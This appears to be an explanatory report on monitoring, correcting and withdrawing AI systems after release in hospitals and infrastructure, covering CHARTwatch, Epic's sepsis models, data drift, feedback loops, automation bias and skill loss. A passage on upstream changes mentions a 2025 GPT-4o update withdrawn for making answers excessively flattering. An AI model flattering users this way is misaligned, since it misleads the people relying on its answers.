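# Ongoing stewardship of AI systems after release in medicine and critical infrastructure

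## What does looking after a released AI system involve?

Stewardship of an AI system is the work of monitoring it, correcting it and, where needed, withdrawing it after release. Hospitals use AI to read scans and predict which patients will get worse. Utilities and transport companies use it to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and advise the people who run a network. The maker (the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market) tests it on the patients, machines and software of the time, but these later change. A system that passed every test can then start to give worse answers while appearing to run normally. The maker shares responsibility for noticing and dealing with this with the operator, meaning the hospital, utility or other organisation that uses the system. Regulators oversee both, usually without taking part in the day-to-day work.

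### A warning model in Toronto

CHARTwatch, a model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has an unusually full public record. It estimates which patients on the general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year, are likely to go to intensive care or die. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Every hour, a program pulls each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs from the hospital's databases, computes a risk score and assigns the patient to a low, medium or high risk group. The model can help patients only through the staff who act on its results. High-risk results go to the phones of the ward's doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Staff should then measure the patient's vital signs every four hours. Twice a day, the charge nurse also receives a list of all patients with their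 risk groups and tries to assign those at highest risk to more experienced nurses.

From November 2019 the team ran the model silently, computing scores without sending them to the ward. Within weeks it found two faults. The hospital had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the team had to rescale the new results before the model could use them. The laboratory's code for sodium was "NA", which the software treated as "not available". A program with either fault can run for months while producing scores that look normal.

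Alerts began for two of the ward's seven medical teams in August 2020, and the full system was running by 20 October. The team kept correcting the system after alerts began. In September it added a newly opened ward location to the query that collects patients' data, and in April 2021 it added an extra medical team that the hospital had opened for COVID-19, then removed it in June. Even small updates like these matter because patients missing from the query get no score, and an accuracy figure computed on the remaining patients would not reveal the omission.

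### Measuring whether it still works

Judging a prediction requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare it with. For CHARTwatch, the ground truth usually arrives within days, when the patient dies, moves to intensive care or goes home. For many other systems, it arrives years later or never.

Suppose that 70 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that a model flags 140 patients, of whom 42 deteriorate. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 42/70, or 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 42/140, or 30%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model gives each of 200 patients a 20% chance of deteriorating, about 40 should deteriorate. If only 20 do, the predicted probabilities are twice as high as they should be, though the model may still rank patients correctly by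 risk.

Positive predictive value is easy to misread because it can fall when fewer patients deteriorate, even if the model works as well as before. If the ward admits healthier patients, so that 35 in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 70, a model with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among patients who stay well will flag 21 true cases and about 102 false ones. Its positive predictive value will drop from 30% to 17%.

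The Toronto results depend heavily on what is counted. The table compares test data from January to May 2020 with live use from August 2020 to March 2022. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Outcome counted | AUC, test to live | Positive predictive value, test to live |
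|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 0.786 to 0.759 | 17% to 26% |
| The same, plus transfer to the step-up unit or palliative care | 0.735 to 0.768 | 31% to 27% |

The model got worse at ranking patients on the narrow outcome, but its alerts became more reliable; on the broad outcome, both changes were reversed. Some of this may be noise, since the test period was short and included the first wave of the pandemic. Still, a hospital that has not decided in advance which measure should trigger a review can find a reassuring figure among these results. Pou-Prom and colleagues call the performance strong and consistent, but it fell somewhat short of the clinicians' recommendation of two false alerts for each true one. The team set the threshold for a positive predictive value of 40% on the broad outcome, but the model achieved 27%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. The team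 does not report calibration.

The alerts are also meant to change the outcome. If a nurse acts on an alert and the patient recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs alter the outcomes later used to judge or retrain it. A new version trained on such records would learn that similar patients are safe. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts through surveys and chart review, then simulated retraining. The simulation closest to what they observed assumed that about one alert in ten saves the patient. They estimated that each round of retraining would reduce CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive rounds.

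Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) tested whether patients were better off with CHARTwatch in a nonrandomised study. According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), the hospital network's own account, unanticipated deaths fell by 26%. Non-palliative deaths occurred in 1.6% of 4,023 admissions with the tool, compared with 2.1% of 9,626 before it. The study also tracked 8,470 admissions to units without CHARTwatch, which helps separate the tool's effect from any general improvement at the hospital. It is still a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, with a pandemic between the two periods. *From compute to care* has five authors, all of whom also co-wrote this study and hold shares in Signal 1, a health AI company that now helps to deploy the tool. The result is decent evidence that the combination of alerts,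 training and closer nursing helped in those 19 months, but not that it kept helping in later years.

### What each party can see and change

St. Michael's both built and ran its system, so the people who heard the nurses' complaints could also rewrite the code. That had begun to change by early 2024, when St. Joseph's, a second hospital in the network, adopted CHARTwatch in partnership with Signal 1, according to Unity Health Toronto's *Innovating care experience with artificial intelligence* (2024). Many hospitals buy their models, such as the Deterioration Index, which scores patients every 15 minutes. Little outside validation of it existed, so *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* tested it on 13,737 patients in eight US hospitals. Hospitals are also still releasing new models. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) in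 North Carolina reported in April 2026 that its deterioration model, live since May 2025, was spreading across Duke's health system.

When one organization makes an AI system and another operates it, they know different things and have different powers. The maker knows the design, training data and test results, and can change or withdraw the model, but it sees how the system performs in use only where operators share their data. The operator sees its own patients or plant, how staff use the output, and changes in local equipment. It can adjust workflows and permitted settings or switch the system off, but it usually cannot repair the model. A regulator relies mainly on what others report and what inspections find. Depending on the law, it can demand corrections or remove a product from the market. Patients and customers are affected by the results, often without knowing that AI was involved,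 and can do little beyond complaining.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators try to align their rules, released a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* in April 2026. The draft makes the maker legally responsible for monitoring but acknowledges that the maker may depend on the hospital for much of the data. A regulator can therefore require information from the maker that only the hospital has. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track the algorithm and its stability while adopting organisations check the safety of the clinical workflow. It also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

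Responsibility can also become unclear within an operator. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model, because a model can be online and statistically sound but still useless on the ward.

### The working cycle

Looking after a released system is a cycle of observing, diagnosing, deciding, acting, and checking that the action worked. An example from Toronto shows most of these steps. Staff reported that a few patients were setting off a very large number of alerts. The rules allowed a new alert whenever a patient left the high-risk group and later returned, so a patient near the threshold could trigger many. In March 2022 the team capped alerts at five per patient and kept the high-risk label visible in its other messages. The published figures end that month,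 so they cannot be used to check whether the cap reduced the demands on staff attention, or whether a sixth alert would ever have mattered.

Diagnosis is where I would expect most of the difficulty to lie

One symptom can have several causes. A falling positive predictive value may mean that patients are healthier, a data feed is broken, nurses are acting on alerts successfully, or there is drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how they relate to outcomes. Retraining helps with some kinds of drift, but retraining on data from a broken feed builds the fault into the next version.

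Monitoring achieves little without a plan for acting on what it finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework used at Stanford Health Care, which checks whether a system runs without errors, stays accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do. Such plans seem to be uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a surveillance plan.

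Switching a system off is one possible action, and it requires a fallback, which is a simpler system or manual procedure that takes over. CHARTwatch was down for 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours, of which 32.5 were unplanned. If a data extraction fails, the model can use data up to three hours old. If the outage affects the ward, staff receive a notice and rely on their own assessments. This works as long as staff can still make those assessments. IMDRF lists the gradual loss of clinical knowledge through over-reliance among the risks of AI-enabled medical devices (products regulated as medical devices in which AI performs part of the medical function).

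The cycle also depends on the kind of system. A fixed model stays the same between releases, so a change in its results suggests that its surroundings or data feed have changed. A retrained model also changes, either in separate versions or continuously, so anyone investigating a fault needs to know which version produced each output. Generative systems, which compose text or images, can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer is weak evidence of deterioration, and monitoring has to separate ordinary variation from a real shift. Many generative systems are also built on another company's general-purpose model, and a change to that model can make them perform worse.

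### Six kinds of monitoring

The broadest attempt to classify this work comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-deployment monitoring into six categories. Post-deployment monitoring means any measurement of an AI system once it is in real use. The right-hand column matches the categories with the Toronto record.

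| Category | What it measures | Counterpart at St. Michael's |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Sensitivity, positive predictive value |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours of downtime, emails when a script fails |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Share of alerts followed by the required vital signs |
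| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Continuous audit of access |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Comparison with ten principles for good machine learning practice |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, such as those on human flourishing | None among the measures the team lists |

NIST staff held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The study describes what practitioners say and write about monitoring but does not test which methods work. Its main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still immature. Participants did not know what to measure, how often to measure it, or what to do about an anomaly, and they left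 open questions such as "Who's responsible for remediating incidents?" Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected them.

The report is particularly relevant to generative AI. It lists Health and Human Services among the participating federal departments, but not Energy or Transportation. Its categories apply fairly easily to a power grid or a waterworks, though its evidence applies less well.

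### Why hospitals and infrastructure differ

Medical harm usually falls on one patient at a time, and it can look just like the illness. On a ward the size of St. Michael's, the difference between a death rate of 2.1% of admissions and one of 1.6% is about 20 deaths a year. If the model stopped providing that benefit, nurses and doctors would probably not notice from the bedside. They could detect the change only by counting deaths across many patients, and a hospital has enough patients to do this.

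Infrastructure runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical processes such as grids, pumps and signals. Engineers build these systems around physical safety limits, so a relay disconnects an overloaded line and a relief valve opens when pressure is too high, whatever the software recommends. Serious failures are rarer than medical errors and easier to notice, but they can spread. On 14 August 2003, alarm software that did not use AI failed in an Ohio utility's control room. The operators did not realise they were losing power lines, and the cascade that followed cut electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

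Dangerous faults are rare, which makes it hard to measure how well a model detects them. An operator can check a demand forecast against actual demand the next day, but only a handful of dangerous faults may occur during the working life of a model built to warn of them. If the model has caught three out of three, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, since a detector with that sensitivity would catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

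## Why do AI systems that worked at release stop working well?

A prediction model contains a pattern taken from past data, and it works for as long as the present resembles that past. To see what can change, write x for the inputs (a patient's age and blood pressure, say, or the temperature and time of day on a power grid) and y for the outcome. The chance of meeting a particular combination is

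P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how common those inputs are and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is given those inputs. If only P(x) changes, the model meets an unfamiliar mix of cases, which statisticians call covariate shift. If P(y | x) changes, the same measurements have come to mean something different, which is concept drift. Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is while the cases themselves look the same as before.

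These changes tend to happen together. A model can also fail because someone altered the data before it reached the model, because it never suited the place where it was used, or because the people who read its output have changed. Nearly all the measured examples come from hospitals, because they record outcomes for thousands of patients a year. AI systems in power grids and waterworks are subject to the same problems, but few measurements from them have been published.

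### A changed mix of patients and a changed amount of disease

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is hard to recognise early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict it. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each hospital patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

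COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the model raised alerts for 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it raised them for 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed healthier patients from the count. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

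Wong and colleagues did not check whether the extra alerts were correct, and many may have been, since the remaining patients were sicker. A shift in inputs can make a model unusable without making it less accurate, by triggering too many alerts. It can also bring in more patients of a kind that was rare in the training data, for whom the model's errors are larger.

A model can lose its calibration when the disease it predicts becomes more or less common. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has sepsis are the odds in the whole population multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's measurements. If the population odds halve and nothing else changes, every patient's odds halve too, so a score that used to mean a 20% risk (odds of 1 to 4) now means about 11% (1 to 8). The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but the model now overestimates each patient's risk.

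Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems, with the threshold at each set to give 60% sensitivity. Among patients without sepsis, 4% set off a false alarm at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet positive predictive value was higher in Oregon (26% against 20%) because sepsis was more than three times as common there (6.4% of the patients studied, against 1.8%).

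Whatever makes a disease more or less common usually also changes the mix of patients, so pure label shift is probably rare. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common, but those hospitals also had more patients with cancer or several illnesses at once, in whom sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other conditions.

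### The same measurements with a new meaning

Concept drift can happen without any change in the patients. Until 2016, doctors and researchers commonly defined sepsis as an infection with signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. International guidelines then redefined it by organ dysfunction, which changed the correct answer for some patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes models trained on the old definition as performing erratically against the new one.

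Electricity forecasting has the same problem, but it develops more slowly. A hot, bright afternoon used to mean high demand on the grid because of air conditioning. Where many homes now have solar panels, the panels meet part of that demand, so a model fitted to data from earlier years will overestimate what the grid has to supply.

Showing that a model has declined requires measuring the same model in the same place, by the same definition, at two dates. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* does roughly this for a sepsis model in intensive care, training it on patients admitted from 2008 to 2010 and then applying it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Out of every 100 of the later patients, 11 had sepsis, and the model missed one more of them than it would have at its earlier performance. It also raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.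 The loss over about nine years was real but moderate, and the comparison does not show how much of it came from changes in patients, treatment or record-keeping.

### Changes upstream

Patient data reaches a model through a chain of instruments, laboratory codes, databases and habits, and different people control each link. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to study how several changes in this chain affected a model that predicts death in hospital.

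One of the changes was a more sensitive troponin test, the same kind of upgrade that forced the CHARTwatch team to rescale its data. Subasri and colleagues examined this change at two hospitals and detected no shift. The model's performance suffered instead because doctors at one hospital began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, and for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. Few people would think of this as a technical change. After each change, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the change in BNP testing.

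A likely reason is that a test order carries information apart from the result. A doctor who requests a D-dimer test suspects a clot, so when doctors request it less often, the model loses some of that information even if the laboratory measures D-dimer as before. The example also suggests that engineers can't judge the risk of an upstream change by how large it looks. A new scanner, a replaced flow meter or a renamed database field may have no effect, or it may invalidate the output for one group of patients or one stretch of pipe while the overall average barely changes.

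The hardest upstream change to notice is one that another company makes to a general-purpose model. A hospital might buy a product that drafts clinical notes by sending text to a large language model run by another firm. That firm can replace or adjust the model while the product's name, version number and screen layout stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the answers excessively flattering. That change was easy to notice, but a hospital could easily miss a slightly greater tendency to leave a drug out of a summary, especially since these systems can give different answers to the same question anyway.

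Documented cases from hospitals and utilities are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare. If a product does not log which version of the underlying model wrote each answer, nobody can trace a worse answer to a change of version. Rao and colleagues recorded a lack of shared information about model components as an obstacle in all their categories of monitoring.

### Poor fit on arrival

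A model can also perform poorly at a particular site from the first day. Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detectable shift, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. For patients aged 65 or older, the move to an academic hospital lowered the AUC by 0.05. A monitoring programme that compared each month with the one before would have missed this problem, because performance had not declined over time.

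Decline and poor fit need different remedies. An operator whose model has declined needs to find out what changed, while one whose model never suited its patients needs to adapt it or do without it, and should have tested it before switching it on. People often confuse the two problems when they compare a maker's published accuracy with a disappointing local result. The best-known example of such a gap is the original Epic Sepsis Model.

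Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, counting cases that either met federal surveillance criteria or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

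At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were correct. Most of the patients it caught were already getting antibiotics promptly. An alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183, or about one in every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the result and called the configuration hypothetical, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the low threshold suited a rapid response team trying to catch more possible cases, that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The point about tuning is fair, since hospitals do choose their own thresholds, but changing the threshold would not improve the AUC, which summarises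 performance over all thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of patients with sepsis missed at the study's threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

Epic trained its sepsis prediction model on cases billed as sepsis and set their onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. When the University of Michigan team tested the model, they discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, the team's senior author, says in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined onset differently.

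*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a University of Michigan study of a sepsis prediction model in 77,000 adults. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when every prediction during the stay counted. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from signs that a doctor was already worried.

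The Michigan results are evidence that the model was a poor fit there and that tests had overstated its performance. They do not show that its performance declined, because nobody had measured it at Michigan by the same standard earlier.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. The new version also continued to perform well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. This substantial improvement came from rebuilding the model. Three years after the new version's release, more than 100 health care organisations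 were still using the original.

The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The new version also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them.

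All four sites were using the new version to send alerts during the study, and a case counted as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so be counted as correct. The original version ran without sending alerts, so any such bias would favour the new version. Sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates at all four sites, which is some evidence that the bias was small.

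Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version of a sepsis model in silent mode at three hospitals near Boston, without adjusting it locally. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, counting only scores before sepsis for patients who developed it. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, and by that measure the model raised 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower AUC is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience.

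### When prevention looks like error

The feedback loop described for CHARTwatch can make an unchanged model appear to get worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and that a model flags 80 of them along with 90 patients who would not. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the cases among those treated.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half of flagged cases |
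|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, or 47% | 40 of 170, or 24% |
| Sepsis among the 830 unflagged | 20, or 2.4% | 20, or 2.4% |

Forty people avoided sepsis, but both measures got worse. An analyst who saw only the right-hand column could easily conclude that the model had drifted and needed retraining.

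Retraining would then harm patients. In the old records, patients who resemble the flagged group had a 47% risk. In the new records they have a 24% risk, because the records contain the effect of treatment and the model has no input that accounts for it. If the hospital sends alerts at a predicted risk of 30%, the retrained model would flag none of these patients. Staff would stop treating them early, and the 40 cases that early treatment had prevented would no longer be prevented. Retraining again on records from that period would restore the 47% estimate and restart the cycle. If the treatment were effective enough to prevent more than about 95% of flagged cases, the sickest patients would have a lower risk in the records than everyone else.

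In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the use and retraining of predictive models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked, and held sensitivity at 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Retraining a mortality model once lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%.

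Using one model also made others less accurate. When a hospital used a model for acute kidney injury and then built a mortality model on the resulting records, the mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the kidney model had changed outcomes it was not built to predict. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

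These losses look much larger than the one Colacci and colleagues estimated for CHARTwatch, but the two studies used different measures and assumptions. Colacci and colleagues based their assumptions on a review of real alerts, whereas Vaid and colleagues tried a range of values and acknowledge that hospitals rarely know the true ones in advance. I find the CHARTwatch estimate more informative about a typical ward, and the higher estimates more informative about what could happen with a model that works very well.

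Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, they recommend that health systems record which patients' care a prediction has influenced, so that analysts at least know which outcomes to treat with suspicion.

Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. This patient does not get it and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. Retraining on such deaths pushes the predicted survival of similar patients even lower. Measured accuracy would look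 excellent throughout, so a hospital monitoring only accuracy would have no reason to investigate.

### Changes in the people who use the system

A model can stay just as accurate while the staff who use it respond to it less, trust it too much, or lose some of their ability to work without it.

Alert fatigue is the first cause to appear in the sepsis studies. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff using the second version of Epic's sepsis model would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. If the model flags 60% of cases and tired staff act on half of its alerts, only 30% of cases get a response, but a report on the model's accuracy will still show 60%. The studies count alerts but not how many staff ignored, so the size of this loss is unclear.

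Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues tested an eight-hour silence, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been true. A hospital that silences alerts should therefore retest the model with the silencing in place.

Clinicians can also rely too much on AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on this. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were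 82% and 46%. The objections are that the AI was fake, that it erred far more often than a product in clinical use would, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment is still good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it can't reliably show how often this happens in clinics.

Training does not seem to stop physicians from being misled by faulty AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the model's advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, while the other group got unaltered advice. The group given faulty advice reasoned less accurately. But everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The cases were also written, so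 there was no patient who could contradict the model.

In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what people call automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty of rejecting any advice when unsure.

### Does using AI erode skill?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI once they have grown used to it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies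 in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). The study could not establish this because it was not randomised, and Sánchez points out that the patients, the season or some other trend could have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

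A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between doctors.

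Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, whereas AI helps most with small adenomas, so they could have missed a loss of vigilance for small growths. They also tested doctors after taking the AI away altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is gone.

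That second difference makes the Polish result more relevant to anyone planning a fallback. An outage affects staff who were using the AI yesterday and expect to use it again tomorrow. Budzyń and colleagues saw the drop under those conditions, and a skill that returns after several months of unaided practice is of little use during a six-hour failure. Still, one study with three months on either side is weak evidence for a general claim, and Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six endoscopists.

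### What a human reviewer can catch

Many hospitals rely on a clinician to review each output and reject the bad ones. This assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, but the reading experiments suggest that they are not. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The study had few readers and an unusually large number of AI errors, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary screening.

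Despite these problems, a human working with AI can still do at least as well as a human alone. In a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. Sánchez suggests that such tasks go well because a radiologist can check a marked spot with little effort by looking at it. Checking a diagnosis that comes with a language model's fluent justification takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly.

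A reviewer is also poorly placed to notice drift, because it shows up only in counts over many patients, which statistical monitoring tracks. But reviewers can record when and why they disagreed with the system. Sánchez proposes tracking those disagreements as a safety signal and regularly testing how well clinicians perform unaided. Neither proposal has yet had a prospective trial. Testing clinicians unaided would also show a hospital whether its fallback works. Infrastructure operators face the same question when they decide how often staff should practise manual control.

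## How can a fall in performance be detected?

Evidence about a released AI system becomes available at different times. A program can inspect inputs and outputs within seconds, and staff act on or dismiss the system's alerts within hours. The correct answer may not be known for weeks, and sometimes it is never known. The early signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of whether the system is right.

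| Signal | Arrives | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Broken feeds, changed units, an unfamiliar mix of cases | Concept drift |
| Outputs | At once | A jump in alerts or in average predicted risk | Errors that leave the overall pattern of outputs unchanged |
| User responses | Within hours | Outputs that staff find wrong or useless | Errors that staff accept |
| Ground truth | After days to years, or never | Accuracy and calibration | Cases nobody tested for, outcomes that treatment changed |

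Each of these signals can have more than one explanation. Alerts may double because of an influenza outbreak or a faulty sensor, and staff may dismiss them because they are wrong or because there are too many. Even ground truth can mislead. If doctors take biopsies only from patients whom a model flags, cancers in the other patients go unrecorded, and the model's sensitivity looks perfect. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues trace work on it to 1983 in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023).

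### Measuring a change in inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how far an input or output has moved. An analyst divides its values into bins, then finds the share of cases in each bin now (p) and in a reference period (q). The index is a sum over the bins:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Suppose a water utility has a model that predicts pump failures from motor temperature. Last year 50% of readings were below 60°C, 30% were between 60 and 70°C, and 20% were higher. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The first bin contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.041, so the population stability index (PSI) is 0.063. No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

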